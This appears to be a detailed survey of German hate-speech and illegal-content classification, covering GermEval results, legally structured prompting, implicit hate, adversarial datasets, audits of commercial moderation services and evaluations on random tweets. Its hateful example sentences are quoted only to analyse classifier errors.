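| Violence | 86.76 (two classes) | 54.84 (six classes) | 27 glorifying tweets among 16,431 |
| Defamation | not included | 83.02 | 415 criminally relevant tweets among 3,263 |

The two violence scores can't be compared because the organisers changed the task. In 2025 they merged several kinds of violent statement into one class because some were too rare. In 2026 systems had to classify each tweet as showing the author's own readiness for violence, a call for others to commit it, support for it, glorification of it, another kind of violent statement, or nothing violent. Labelling support as glorification therefore counted as an error only in 2026. A program that labelled every tweet non-violent would have scored 48% under the 2025 rules and 16% under the 2026 rules.

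When Steigerwald and colleagues wrote their paper, the organisers' overview paper was still in press and the test labels were still secret. The winners therefore give only one score per task and can't say how many subversive or glorifying tweets their system found. For the two tasks with only two classes, we can estimate the F1 for the harmful class. If harmful tweets were as common in the test data as in the training data, a macro-F1 of 89.56% means an F1 of about 81% for calls to action, and 83.02% means about 70% for criminally relevant tweets.

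### How nine models voted

Steigerwald and colleagues relied on a vote among models that make different mistakes. If three models each got 10% of tweets wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least two of them would be wrong together on only 2.8%. Real models tend to stumble over the same difficult tweets, so the team tried to make theirs as different as possible:

1. They chose five language models. Four had 7 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), including two versions of LLäMmlein, a model trained only on German. The fifth was Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion.
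2. They had GPT-5.4 write 2,634 artificial tweets for the rare classes and used these only for training.
3. They fine-tuned the models in two ways. In one, the model writes out the name of a class. In the other, an extra layer on top of the model picks the class directly.
4. They varied the training data. Some models learned all four tasks and some only one. For violence and the democratic order, a third group never saw tweets from the large "nothing" class and learned only to tell the remaining classes apart.
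5. They divided the training tweets into five parts and trained each combination five times, leaving out a different part each time and testing the model on it. This is called cross-validation. The three best of the five models became a group of three voters.
6. For each task they put together three such groups, and the class with the most votes out of nine won.

The first six voters all agreed on roughly nine tweets in ten. The last three could change the result on only 3.5% to 7.1% of tweets, depending on the task. In the democratic-order task, they changed the result on 71% of these tweets, nearly always by moving a tweet out of the "nothing" class and usually into "criticism".

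The winning scores slightly overstate the system's performance, because the team submitted six versions and the published figure for each task is the best of the six. For the violence task, the second version did best. Later versions did better in cross-validation but worse on the secret test, and the last one fell from 66% to 51%. A newspaper that tested software only on the data used to develop it could likewise choose a worse version.

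The method also needs a lot of computing power. The team trained 469 models to choose from, which took about 4,000 hours on graphics processors. If the nine voters run one after another, a single tweet takes 6 to 13 seconds, so 10,000 comments would take 17 to 36 hours. Running the voters in parallel is faster but needs much more memory.

### Why the rare classes are hard

The training data contained 27 real tweets that glorified violence, which is very few to learn from. GPT-5.4 generated 81 more, so three quarters of the training examples for that class came from another language model. Steigerwald and colleagues did not measure how varied the artificial tweets were and concede that these may have added little.

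Rare classes also make the scores unstable. If the 2026 test had the same mix of classes as the training data, it contained about seven glorifying tweets. Finding one more of them would raise the macro-F1 for the violence task by roughly two points, and the team's best and worst versions were only 4.5 points apart.

The organisers had already had this problem in 2025, when they found only 29 subversive tweets and 48 agitating ones among 9,307. They added 1,341 tweets from two other German collections, which supplied about 400 of the 447 agitating tweets in the final data. The added tweets probably also explain why user mentions were far more common in this task (0.13 per tweet) than in the calls to action task (0.01). A classifier could have learned to treat a mention as a sign of agitation, which would not help it on Twitter in general. Because so many tweets were added in 2025, the nearly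 identical scores for the democratic order in the two years are not a fair comparison either.

More labelled examples would not solve everything, because the labels blur the line between lawful criticism and agitation. The organisers' example of agitation is a tweet complaining that EU politicians earn 20,000 a month and let "us" go under. They define agitation as things like spreading banned propaganda or defacing the flag, but the tweet does neither and reads like ordinary, if angry, criticism.

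In *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, Ludwig and Altmann (2025) found the same problem with subversive tweets. They tested three language models with four kinds of prompt, and on average the combinations recognised only 26% of these tweets. About 64% of the subversive tweets that every combination got wrong called for the chancellor or the governing party to go, without making clear that anyone should use force. One urged people to get family and friends to vote nationalist. If a platform deleted such a tweet as subversive, it would be removing election campaigning.

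The winner of this task in 2025 added labels of the same doubtful kind. Köpcke (2025), in *nymera@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, combined three BERT-type models. After a first run, Köpcke picked out 13 test tweets whose predictions seemed wrong, labelled them by hand and added them to the training data. Some of these tweets called for voting out all the established parties, which voters in a democracy are entitled to do. The official labels stayed secret, but the system had now trained on some of the tweets used to score it. It scored 71% with the additions, but the fairer figure is the 69% it scored without them, level with the best Würzburg entry.

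### Prompting against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning beat prompting in both years, often by a wide margin. Steigerwald and colleagues compared the two for every model, after a program had searched for the prompt that worked best. These are macro-F1 scores from cross-validation, averaged over the three best of five runs:

| Task | 128-billion model, prompted | 128-billion model, fine-tuned | LLäMmlein 7B, fine-tuned |
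|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 79 | 87 | 86 |
| Democratic order | 35 | 71 | 68 |
| Violence | 36 | 59 | 54 |
| Defamation | 71 | 84 | 82 |

Fine-tuning improved the large model by 20 points on average. When fine-tuned, the much smaller LLäMmlein also beat the prompted large model on every task. This is useful for a newspaper with a few thousand labelled comments, which could run a model of that size on its own hardware.

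Some of the gain from fine-tuning probably comes from learning how the annotators applied the written definition, rather than from recognising harm better. A prompted model works from the definition itself. If the annotators habitually labelled "Merkel must go" as subversive, a fine-tuned model would learn to do the same and score higher, even where the definition supported the prompted model's answer. The largest gain, 36 points, came in the democratic-order task, where the labels seem to differ most from the definition.

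Gnadt and colleagues' fine-tuned and prompted models were much closer on defamation, nearly tying again on the secret test at 74% and 72%. The team ran its open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and allowed GPT-5.5 only a very short answer. The competitions therefore leave open how well the strongest current models would do if allowed to reason step by step.

As with those two models, the prompted system in the 2025 violence task missed less but raised more false alarms. It was Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which the organisers had prompted as a simple comparison. Its published averages allow the same reconstruction as the winner's:

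| Violence task, 2025 | Violent tweets found, of 241 | Violent tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLäMmlein 7B, fine-tuned | 171 | 70 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 223 | 18 | 489 |

The prompted model scored 69% and finished near the bottom. Moderators using it would have had to read 712 flagged tweets instead of 213 to find the extra 52 violent ones. Automatically deleting the tweets it flagged would have removed more than two harmless tweets for each violent one.

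Prompted models can also score higher in a team's own tests than in the contest. Ludwig and Altmann tried their prompts on 200 tweets, 50 from each class, and reached an F1 of 57%. In the official test, 84% of the tweets belonged to the "nothing" class, and the best of their late entries scored 38%. The different mix of classes probably explains much of the drop. The organisers' simple word-counting program scored 47% on the official test.

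### Old tweets from one network

All this evidence, apart from the tweets that the organisers added, comes from one Twitter community about ten years ago. Its members discussed Angela Merkel, refugees and the press, using the slang and hashtags of 2015. The targets and coded words have changed since then. Newspaper readers also write differently from the followers of an extremist group.

The test was also easier than a new forum would be because the test tweets came from the same discussions as the training tweets. The organisers had split the tweets at random, and nearly all of the 2025 collection consisted of comments on just 54 posts. Steigerwald and colleagues say their system would need new testing before being used on another platform or under another country's law.

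Harmful tweets are probably also much rarer in ordinary traffic. The winning system in the 2025 violence task wrongly flagged only 1.4% of harmless tweets. If one tweet in a thousand were violent and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 95% of its flags would be wrong. Measuring the actual share of wrong flags would require a representative sample of posts.

### Classifying posts by criminal offence

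The tweets that the organisers added in 2025 came from two collections with labels for criminal relevance. The larger one, DeTox, contains 10,278 German tweets that people without legal training labelled for toxicity, hate speech and possible offences. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) points out that DeTox has about nine toxicity labels for every label of illegality. Even a perfect detector of toxic tweets, if used to find crimes, would therefore be wrong about roughly eight in nine of the tweets it flagged.

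The other collection was labelled with more legal expertise. *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes how six public prosecutors who deal with reported hate comments every day labelled 351 comments. Trained students and academic staff then labelled another 839, using guidelines based on a workshop with the prosecutors. Most of the comments came from DeTox and a similar collection, and GPT-3.5 wrote 125 of them. The new labels differed considerably from the old ones, which Kums and colleagues attribute partly to the earlier annotators' lack of legal expertise.

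The comments were sorted into four groups: banned propaganda and symbols, incitement and threats, insult and defamation, and presumably legal comments. Offences within a group can be hard to separate. One comment calls Olaf Scholz corrupt, which suggests malicious gossip, and a puppet pig, which is an insult. Other comments broke several laws at once, and 88 belonged to more than one group.

The slogan "Ausländer/Türken/Muslime raus!" (foreigners, Turks, Muslims out) is labelled legal because, on its own, it is generally protected as free expression. A comment saying that all Muslims should be shot is labelled incitement. Most moderators would regard both as hate speech, so a classifier trained on these labels would leave up many comments that a newspaper wants to remove.

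The two groups of students and staff reached kappas of 0.61 and 0.81 before they discussed their disagreements, well above the values in the 2025 competition. The comparison is rough because the comments and categories differed, but it suggests that advice from prosecutors makes labels more consistent.

Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, tested language models on incitement to hatred under section 130 and found a large gap between the models and legal experts. Models given only abstract legal knowledge often contradicted themselves. Those given concrete definitions recognised the group under attack reasonably well, but struggled to decide whether the post incited hatred or violence against it.

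Von Cossel tried to close the gap by having an ordinary program, rather than the language model, make the final decision. A legal researcher broke the first paragraph of section 130 into yes-or-no questions about whether the post incites hatred or calls for violence, whether its target is a protected group, and whether it could disturb the public peace. The model answers each question, and the program combines the answers by fixed rules, so a single "no" to a required element means the post does not count as an offence.

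One post in the data calls Germans "potatoes" and a subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out. Von Cossel reads it as a call for violence against a protected group. It is still not punishable under this provision, because a disturbance of the public peace requires a realistic threat of exclusion, which the majority population does not face. A model that reacts only to violent language would wrongly classify the post as punishable.

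Von Cossel compared this method with two ordinary prompts on 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. The short prompt contained only the task, and the long one contained the legal definitions and the order in which to apply them:

| | Short prompt: precision / recall | Long prompt: precision / recall | Separate questions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% / 89% | 49% / 69% | 86% / 89% |
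| GPT-4o | 37% / 91% | 34% / 99% | 83% / 84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28% / 100% | 37% / 93% | 48% / 91% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% / 97% | 29% / 100% | 73% / 14% |

With ordinary prompts, most flags were wrong. The long prompt contained the same legal reasoning but hardly helped, so the improvement for Mistral Large and GPT-4o seems to come from forcing the models to follow that reasoning. The method failed with GPT-5 mini, which missed 86% of the punishable posts. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, which used older models, a similar decision tree had raised F1 only from 0.39 to 0.42, partly because the model for detecting incitement to hatred hardly worked.

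These impressive figures warrant caution. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, which shares its name with the method, and the test left out 132 posts on which the lay annotators disagreed, probably including many of the hardest. A legal expert labelled a separate sample of 102 posts and found only nine punishable. On this sample, GPT-4o with separate questions found eight of the nine but wrongly flagged five others, so its precision fell to 62%. With the long prompt, it found all nine but wrongly flagged 22 others.

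Von Cossel suggests first using a simple prompt to catch nearly every suspicious post, then using the separate questions to remove most of the false alarms before a legal expert looks at the rest. The second step would also discard some punishable posts, which the expert would never see.

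## Why hate without slurs is missed and harmless speech is flagged

Implicit hate attacks a group without slurs or open threats, and people recognise it because they know something that the text leaves out. Software often misses it. The same software also flags harmless comments, for example when someone quotes an insult in order to object to it. Both mistakes happen largely because models learn that certain words tend to appear in hateful posts and then rely too heavily on those words.

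### What the reader has to know

*Understanding Abuse* (2017) defines explicit abuse as language that is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, such as a racial slur, and implicit abuse as language that does not immediately suggest abuse. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) points out that, in practice, researchers usually tell the two apart just by checking whether a text contains slurs or profanity. This is quick, but it classes "All Muslims should be shot" as implicit, even though nobody needs background knowledge to understand it. It therefore makes sense to treat open threats as explicit too.

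These six invented comments show the main forms of implicit hate:

| Form | Comment | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "Bei denen arbeitet nur das Sozialamt." (With that lot, only the welfare office does any work.) | "That lot" are immigrants, whom people often accuse of living on benefits |
| Demeaning comparison | "Mein Hund hat schneller Deutsch gelernt als die." (My dog learned German faster than they did.) | "They" are immigrants, and the remark ranks them below an animal |
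| Euphemism | "Man sollte ihnen bei der Heimreise behilflich sein." (Someone should help them with their journey home.) | The people live here and do not want to leave |
| Irony | "Noch eine Moschee, genau das hat uns gefehlt." (Another mosque, just what we needed.) | The writer does not want a mosque |
| Coded word | "Da waren wieder Goldstücke am Werk." (Nuggets of gold have been at work again.) | "Goldstücke" is a sarcastic name for refugees |
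| Reply | "Dann schließt mal eure Fahrräder ab." (Better lock up your bikes, then.) | The post above announced that a Roma family had moved in, and a common stereotype portrays Roma as thieves |

Some of this knowledge is tied to a particular time. The name "Goldstücke" goes back to 2016, when the Social Democrat Martin Schulz said that what refugees bring is worth more than gold. Most of the GermEval tweets were posted before August of that year, so a model trained on them had little chance to learn the word.

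In other cases the text alone doesn't show whether a post is hateful. A Muslim resident could post the sentence about the mosque and mean it. The advice about bikes is usually sensible, but a program that receives only that sentence has to give the same answer whether the post above it was about a Roma family or a series of thefts at the station, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

*Oddballs and Misfits* (Wiegand and Ruppenhofer, 2024) describes a form of hate that is even harder to detect. One example is "Gays sprinkle flour over their gardens for good luck", which contains no negative word and repeats no familiar stereotype but portrays gay people as odd. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer used crowdworkers to build a collection of such sentences about seven groups. A program that looks for negative language, or checks posts against a list of known stereotypes, would probably miss most of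 them.

### How much visible hate is implicit

Haim and Hoven (2022), in *Hate speech's double damage*, tried to measure which kinds of hate German users see. They collected 153,761 tweets by or to members of state parliaments, 16,973 YouTube comments on videos found by searching for mayors, and 455,003 comments under newspaper articles on climate. Eleven coders labelled 11,226 of these posts. Haim and Hoven then trained a separate classifier for each of five categories and ran all five on the rest.

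Haim and Hoven found at least one category in 21% of the tweets, 16% of the YouTube comments and 23% of the newspaper comments. Devaluation of ideas or behaviour was by far the most common, appearing in 16% of the newspaper comments, compared with 4% for insults. They conclude that most visible hate speech is rather implicit devaluation.

However, Haim and Hoven count much more than attacks on protected groups as "hate speech". One tweet in their devaluation category asks the far-right politician Björn Höcke why he keeps thinking that what he does is relevant. The tweet is rude, but it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a group. Among the 11,226 hand-labelled posts, the coders found racist degradation in only 50, degradation based on gender in 46 and based on religion in 17, or about 1% altogether. These were too few to train classifiers, so Haim and Hoven left these categories out of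 the large count.

The classifier may also be part of the reason devaluation appears so much more common than insults. The coders found insults in 9.2% of the posts they read, but the classifier found them in only about 4% of each collection. The coders found devaluation in 14% of posts, close to the classifier's 13% of tweets and 16% of newspaper comments. Devaluation was therefore only about one and a half times as common as insults in the hand-labelled posts, compared with up to four times in the classifier's results.

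Haim and Hoven also collected the posts after moderation, when platforms and newspapers had presumably already deleted many of the cruder ones. This would make politely worded contempt look more common than it was among all the posts users wrote. The study is good evidence that contempt without crude vocabulary is common in German comment sections, but it doesn't show how much of the hatred against groups is implicit.

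### Why models rely on particular words

Developers train a model by adjusting it until its answers match the labels as often as possible. If a word appears mainly in hateful posts, the model can easily label most posts containing it correctly by treating the word itself as a sign of hate.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a collection of English posts, 85% of the sentences containing certain neutral words for minorities were labelled "hate speech". A program that flagged every sentence with one of these words would be right for 85% of these sentences, but nearly always wrong in ordinary conversation, where people mention their gay brother or a Jewish holiday.

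Models can learn individual writers' habits in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues cite an English dataset in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A model trained on it could score well by recognising that author's favourite phrases.

A single word is often a poor guide even to a sentence's literal meaning. Schneider and Goldzycher (2024), in *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection*, compare "all police orders should be executed", a call for obedience, with "all police staff should be executed", a call for killing. Newer models process words in combination and can usually tell such sentences apart, but they can still give some words too much weight.

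Training data also contains too few examples of implicit hate for classifiers to learn from. Hate is rare in a random sample of posts, so researchers often search for offensive or group-related keywords to find posts worth labelling. Searches for offensive words find few examples of hate expressed without them. In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue that the design of existing datasets makes implicit abuse difficult to learn, and propose building a separate dataset for each subtype.

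Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) studied negative remarks about groups in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*. They contrast "Muslims contaminate our planet" with "Muslims despise terrorism". Both sentences pair the same group with negative words, but only the first is abusive, so a model has to identify who does what to whom. Another dataset, *Euphemistic Abuse* (Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues, 2023), covers euphemisms.

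Studying the subtypes one at a time seems sensible for research, but a newspaper needs a system that handles all of them, including those nobody has catalogued yet.

The labels for subtle cases are also less reliable. Haim and Hoven's coders agreed less about devaluation than about insults (Fleiss's kappa of 0.51 against 0.64). When annotators disagree, the model is trained on contradictory examples. The annotators often don't see the surrounding discussion either, which was a problem in the newspaper test by Weber and colleagues.

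### German sentences written to expose the problem

An ordinary test set gives a single score for a mixture of easy and hard posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) tests which kinds of sentence a model gets wrong. For each of ten languages, a native speaker with experience of hate speech research wrote several types of short sentence, each clearly hateful or clearly harmless. Templates then put the names of different groups into the same sentence. The German part has about 3,600 sentences and covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Jews and refugees.

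Röttger and colleagues tested XLM-T, a multilingual language model that they had fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. It had not been trained on any German hate speech dataset, which makes it a weak stand-in for the systems German newspapers use. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, later ran the same sentences through GELECTRA, a German language model. They first fine-tuned it on German social media posts and newspaper comments, then again with GAHD, a new dataset that they had built to correct its mistakes. The table gives the share of sentences each version classified correctly:

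| Type of sentence | Correct answer | XLM-T | GELECTRA | GELECTRA with GAHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dehumanisation | Hateful | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 68% | 93% | 96% |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 68% | 36% | 94% |
| Positive mention of a group | Harmless | 59% | 24% | 77% |
| Negated hateful statement | Harmless | 29% | 24% | 58% |
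| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 32% | 29% | 70% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 35% | 37% | 66% |
| Abuse of politicians and other unprotected groups | Harmless | 34% | 62% | 95% |

Before the GAHD training, GELECTRA found nearly all the open dehumanisation but missed a quarter of the implicit derogation. It also wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the neutral mentions of minorities (sentences like "I live with two trans people") and three quarters of the positive ones. XLM-T did better on both, although it had not been trained on any German hate speech dataset. GELECTRA probably learned from its German training posts to recognise slurs and also to associate any mention of a minority with hate.

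Counter-speech means replies that challenge hate, such as "Hört auf zu sagen, dass Flüchtlinge faul sind" (Stop saying that refugees are lazy). These replies repeat much of the wording they object to. XLM-T and the first version of GELECTRA each flagged roughly two thirds or more of such sentences. A newspaper that deleted comments flagged by these models would often silence readers who were challenging hate.

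Quoted hate can be hard for people to classify too. Some of the first sentences Goldzycher and colleagues collected for GAHD quoted hate without showing what the writer thought of it, and annotators disagreed about how to label them. The team then asked annotators to include a subtle hint of the writer's attitude. This made the labels more reliable, but real users don't add such hints to help a classifier.

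*Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples. German does have some, such as *Krüppel* (cripple), which disability activists used in the late 1970s when they founded the *Krüppelbewegung* (cripples' movement). The same word from a stranger would be an insult, and a classifier that receives only the text usually can't tell who is writing.

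### Why fixing one mistake can worsen the other

Goldzycher and colleagues built GAHD by having people try to fool GELECTRA. They collected 10,996 texts in four rounds and retrained the model after each:

1. Seven annotators made up texts that they thought the model would misclassify. They succeeded with 41% of them.
2. The team translated English texts that other researchers had written for the same purpose, kept those that fooled the German model, and had annotators check them.
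3. The model searched a million sentences from German newspapers for hate speech, and annotators checked its most confident finds.
4. Annotators changed difficult texts just enough to turn a hateful one into a harmless one, or the reverse.

The third round shows how the rarity of hate speech makes most flags wrong. The model flagged 8,056 of the million sentences, or 0.8%. The dataset contains 3,227 of these, and only 48 were hate speech. More than 98% of the 3,227 were false alarms, even though the annotators had started with the sentences the model was most certain about.

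To compare the rounds, the team added 800 examples from each one separately to the original training data, and then 800 drawn from all four. The results on the German HateCheck sentences show how closely the two kinds of mistake are linked:

| Added training examples | Hateful share of the source | Implicit derogation recognised | Neutral mentions left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 36% |
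| 800 translated texts | 74% | 98% | 4% |
| 800 newspaper sentences | 1.5% | 44% | 81% |
| 800 from all four rounds | 42% | 78% | 91% |

With the mostly hateful translations, the model found nearly all the implicit hate but flagged 96% of the neutral mentions. The newspaper sentences had the opposite effect. Each set had apparently just made the model more or less likely to flag sentences in general, much as moving the threshold would. Only the mixture greatly reduced the false alarms without making the model miss more implicit derogation. But with the mixture, the model missed more than a quarter of the hateful sentences phrased as questions, up from 2%. A vendor that advertises better detection of implicit hate should therefore also report how the change affected false alarms on neutral mentions of the same groups.

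Despite these improvements, it is unclear whether the GAHD training would help much in a real forum. HateCheck sentences are short and unambiguous, and the GAHD annotators were also told to avoid borderline cases. On the ordinary German test sets, which consist of real posts and comments, GELECTRA's score fell slightly after the second round of GAHD training. This may be because those test sets have the same skew as the original training data, so a model loses points when it stops treating every mention of a minority as a sign of hate.

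In *Digging deeper*, Paasch-Colberg, van Aken and colleagues tested the model of the Berlin research project NOHATE on real comments. They labelled 11,263 German comments on migration from news sites, right-wing blogs and social media, and recorded the target and form of each attack, which let them trace the model's errors. Its precision for hateful comments was low. It often mistook offensive language for hate speech and misclassified comments that mentioned migrants or refugees.

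The NOHATE model also often misclassified comments that dehumanised people or called for violence or death. This complicates the explanation based on slurs, since such comments are usually explicit. Paasch-Colberg and colleagues point to the rarity of extreme hate in their data. A model trained on few examples of a form of hate can misclassify it even when it is obvious to a reader.

### An audit of five commercial services

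Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. All the texts were in English, so the error rates don't carry over directly to German. The audit is still relevant to German newspapers because they can buy similar services and rarely have the means to test them on this scale.

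The researchers used four collections of texts, with hateful and harmless examples in roughly equal numbers. The table compares two of them. Civil Comments consists of longer online comments with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implicit hate:

| | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
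|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service missed more hate in SBIC than in the other collection, and OpenAI and Perspective missed over half of the hate in SBIC. Google missed the least in both collections, but only because it flagged at least half of the harmless content. Amazon did best overall, though a far larger share of its flags would be wrong in a real forum, where hate is rarer.

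Miss rates were even higher on ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate written largely by a language model. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences, Microsoft 64% and Amazon 52%. The paper gives a miss rate of 33% for OpenAI, but the accuracy it reports for the same test implies about 54%.

Some of these misses come from where the threshold was set. Perspective would score a hateful sentence from ToxiGen higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless sentences, so the researchers could have lowered the threshold and found much more hate before false alarms became a serious problem.

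### Which groups the errors affect

Over-flagging mainly affected texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In one extreme case, Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, at least 185 harmless sentences were flagged.

Such a result could simply mean that the sentences about one group were harder than those about another. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues replaced only the word for a majority group in a sentence with one for a minority and compared the scores. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which can easily push a harmless sentence over the threshold. OpenAI's service was the least biased in this experiment.

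The audit is less clear about which groups' attackers the services miss. Its abstract and conclusion highlight implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people, but its detailed discussion lists disabled, Asian and Latinx people as the groups with too little protection. Words for Asian and Latinx people raised the scores very little, and sometimes lowered them. This fits the researchers' explanation that training data contains too few attacks on these groups for the models to associate their names with hate. Because they rely on such words, the services can block one group's harmless posts and also miss attacks on another group.

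Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and estimated how much each word contributed to a score. Depending on the service, they attributed 6% to 27% of the false alarms to a group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence, 6% to 9% to counter-speech and up to 10% to reclaimed slurs. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses. In other misses, a positive word such as "lucky" or "brave" had lowered the score of a hateful sentence.

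These are shares of the errors, so they depend on what the collections contained. They also include disputed cases, because for 19% to 30% of the misses the researchers could not decide whether the text was hateful or thought it was not. The true miss rates for implicit hate are probably somewhat lower than the table suggests.

In the Weizenbaum Institute interview *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), Hartmann points out that many websites use the same few services, so a flaw in one of them can spread across the internet. A user whose harmless comment is removed from one newspaper's forum may see the same happen on another's.

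### People who write in dialect

A classifier can also disadvantage people because of how they write. In the United States, researchers have found that hate speech classifiers are more likely to flag African American English. Hartmann and colleagues read false alarms and attributed up to 7% of them to dialect.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* that more than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. They gave ten language models, including GPT-5 Mini, pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard German and one in a dialect such as Bavarian or Low German. The models had to assign adjectives to the two writers. All ten linked the dialect writers to negative traits such as being uneducated. The models also tended to associate them with unfriendliness, whereas Germans in surveys consider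 dialect speakers friendly.

A model that rates a Bavarian writer as unfriendly might also be more likely to flag the writer's comments, but this is a guess, because Bui and colleagues did not test the models on moderation. Hateful comments in dialect could also be missed, since Perspective returned errors for some dialect comments in the test by Weber and colleagues, and each error counted as "not hateful". A newspaper in Bavaria or Austria would benefit from including dialect comments in its own trial.

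### What large language models improve

Large language models are trained on far more text than GELECTRA and can recognise many of the stereotypes and allusions that implicit hate relies on. Goldzycher and colleagues tested several on a part of GAHD not used for training. GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 with no examples in the prompt and 0.83 with five. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.70 and Perspective 0.61. Fine-tuning on the rest of GAHD brought GELECTRA, a much smaller model, to 0.82, about level with GPT-4.

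The two moderation services shared 315 errors, mostly missed hate, and many of these texts used an unusual name for the group under attack. The language models shared only 30 errors, all of them false alarms, many on counter-speech or reports of hate crimes.

The errors that all the models shared don't show that large language models have stopped missing implicit hate and are now only oversensitive, because the comparison included some weak models. Without examples, the smallest of these, LeoLM 7B, scored 0.305, while a program that flagged every text would have scored 0.296. If LeoLM flagged nearly everything, it missed almost no hate, so hate that other models missed could hardly appear among the shared errors. The 30 texts do show that GPT-4 still mistook some counter-speech for hate, even with examples in its prompt.

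Later German studies point to similar strengths and weaknesses. In the *HICC* test, context helped newer models most with the posts that ordinary moderation tools had rated least suspicious, which probably include much of the implicit hate. That test could not measure false alarms. In the study by Umansky and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with its most sensitive prompt missed very few hateful or toxic comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

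GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are old by now, and current models would very likely do better on sentences as short and clear as those in HateCheck. A newspaper can easily check this, since Röttger and colleagues have published all their test sentences. But the sentences have been online since 2022 and may be in a new model's training data, so the newspaper would learn more by adding some counter-speech, quotations and neutral mentions of minorities from its own forum.

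## One day of Twitter: what removal without human review would do

Nearly all the tests described so far used texts that researchers had searched for, selected or written themselves. Software that deletes posts on its own has to handle everything people write, including football talk, adverts and ordinary insults. Two linked studies, both of which included German, tested this by drawing tweets at random from a single day in September 2022 and having people label them.

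### Why random posts are a harder and fairer test

A dataset built from keyword searches leaves out most of what people post. A random sample includes those posts, which makes the test harder because the software has many more chances to flag something harmless. The test is also fairer, because each kind of mistake counts as often as it would occur on the platform. For example, a model might wrongly flag people who swear at their internet provider. Testing it on posts found by searching for the names of minorities would mostly miss this mistake, but testing it on a random sample would show how often it happens.

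The drawback is the amount of labelling. For the first study, annotators had to read 20,000 German tweets to find roughly 200 they considered hateful.

### Capturing and labelling a day of tweets

The tweets come from a dataset that Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Just Another Day on Twitter*. It contains almost 375 million tweets from the 24 hours starting at 15:00 UTC on 20 September 2022. The team fetched each second's tweets separately, ten minutes after they were posted. About half of the collected tweets were retweets. German made up 0.7% of the rest, or roughly 1.3 million tweets.

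For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 20,000 of these tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, mostly because so many were obviously harmless.

Manuel Tonneau also led the larger study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 audit with 540,000 labelled tweets. For each language or country, the team used 30,000 random tweets and another 15,000 from a sample that favoured tweets with more likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes. Agreement among the German annotators (Fleiss's kappa of 0.62) was about the same as among the annotators of the newspaper comments in HOCON34k.

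The labels for hateful tweets were much less certain than those for harmless ones. Of 423 hateful tweets in one of the audit team's checks, only 103 had been marked as hateful by all three annotators, and 169 by only one. The lead author reviewed every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful, and presumably decided many of the cases where they disagreed.

### How far the German scores fell

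Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available models on the HateCheck test sentences, on a sample of existing academic datasets and on their random tweets. These are the German results for five of the models, measured by average precision:

| | HateCheck sentences | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELECTRA with GAHD | 97.2% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Perspective | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
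| BERT trained on GermEval 2018 | 82.1% | 22.6% | 8.5% |
| Aya 23 8B, prompted | 86.0% | 21.6% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 84.2% | 18.9% | 5.8% |

The best open model was the one Goldzycher and colleagues trained on sentences written to fool it. Its lead over Perspective on the random tweets is too small to show that it is better, because the margin of error was about five points either way.

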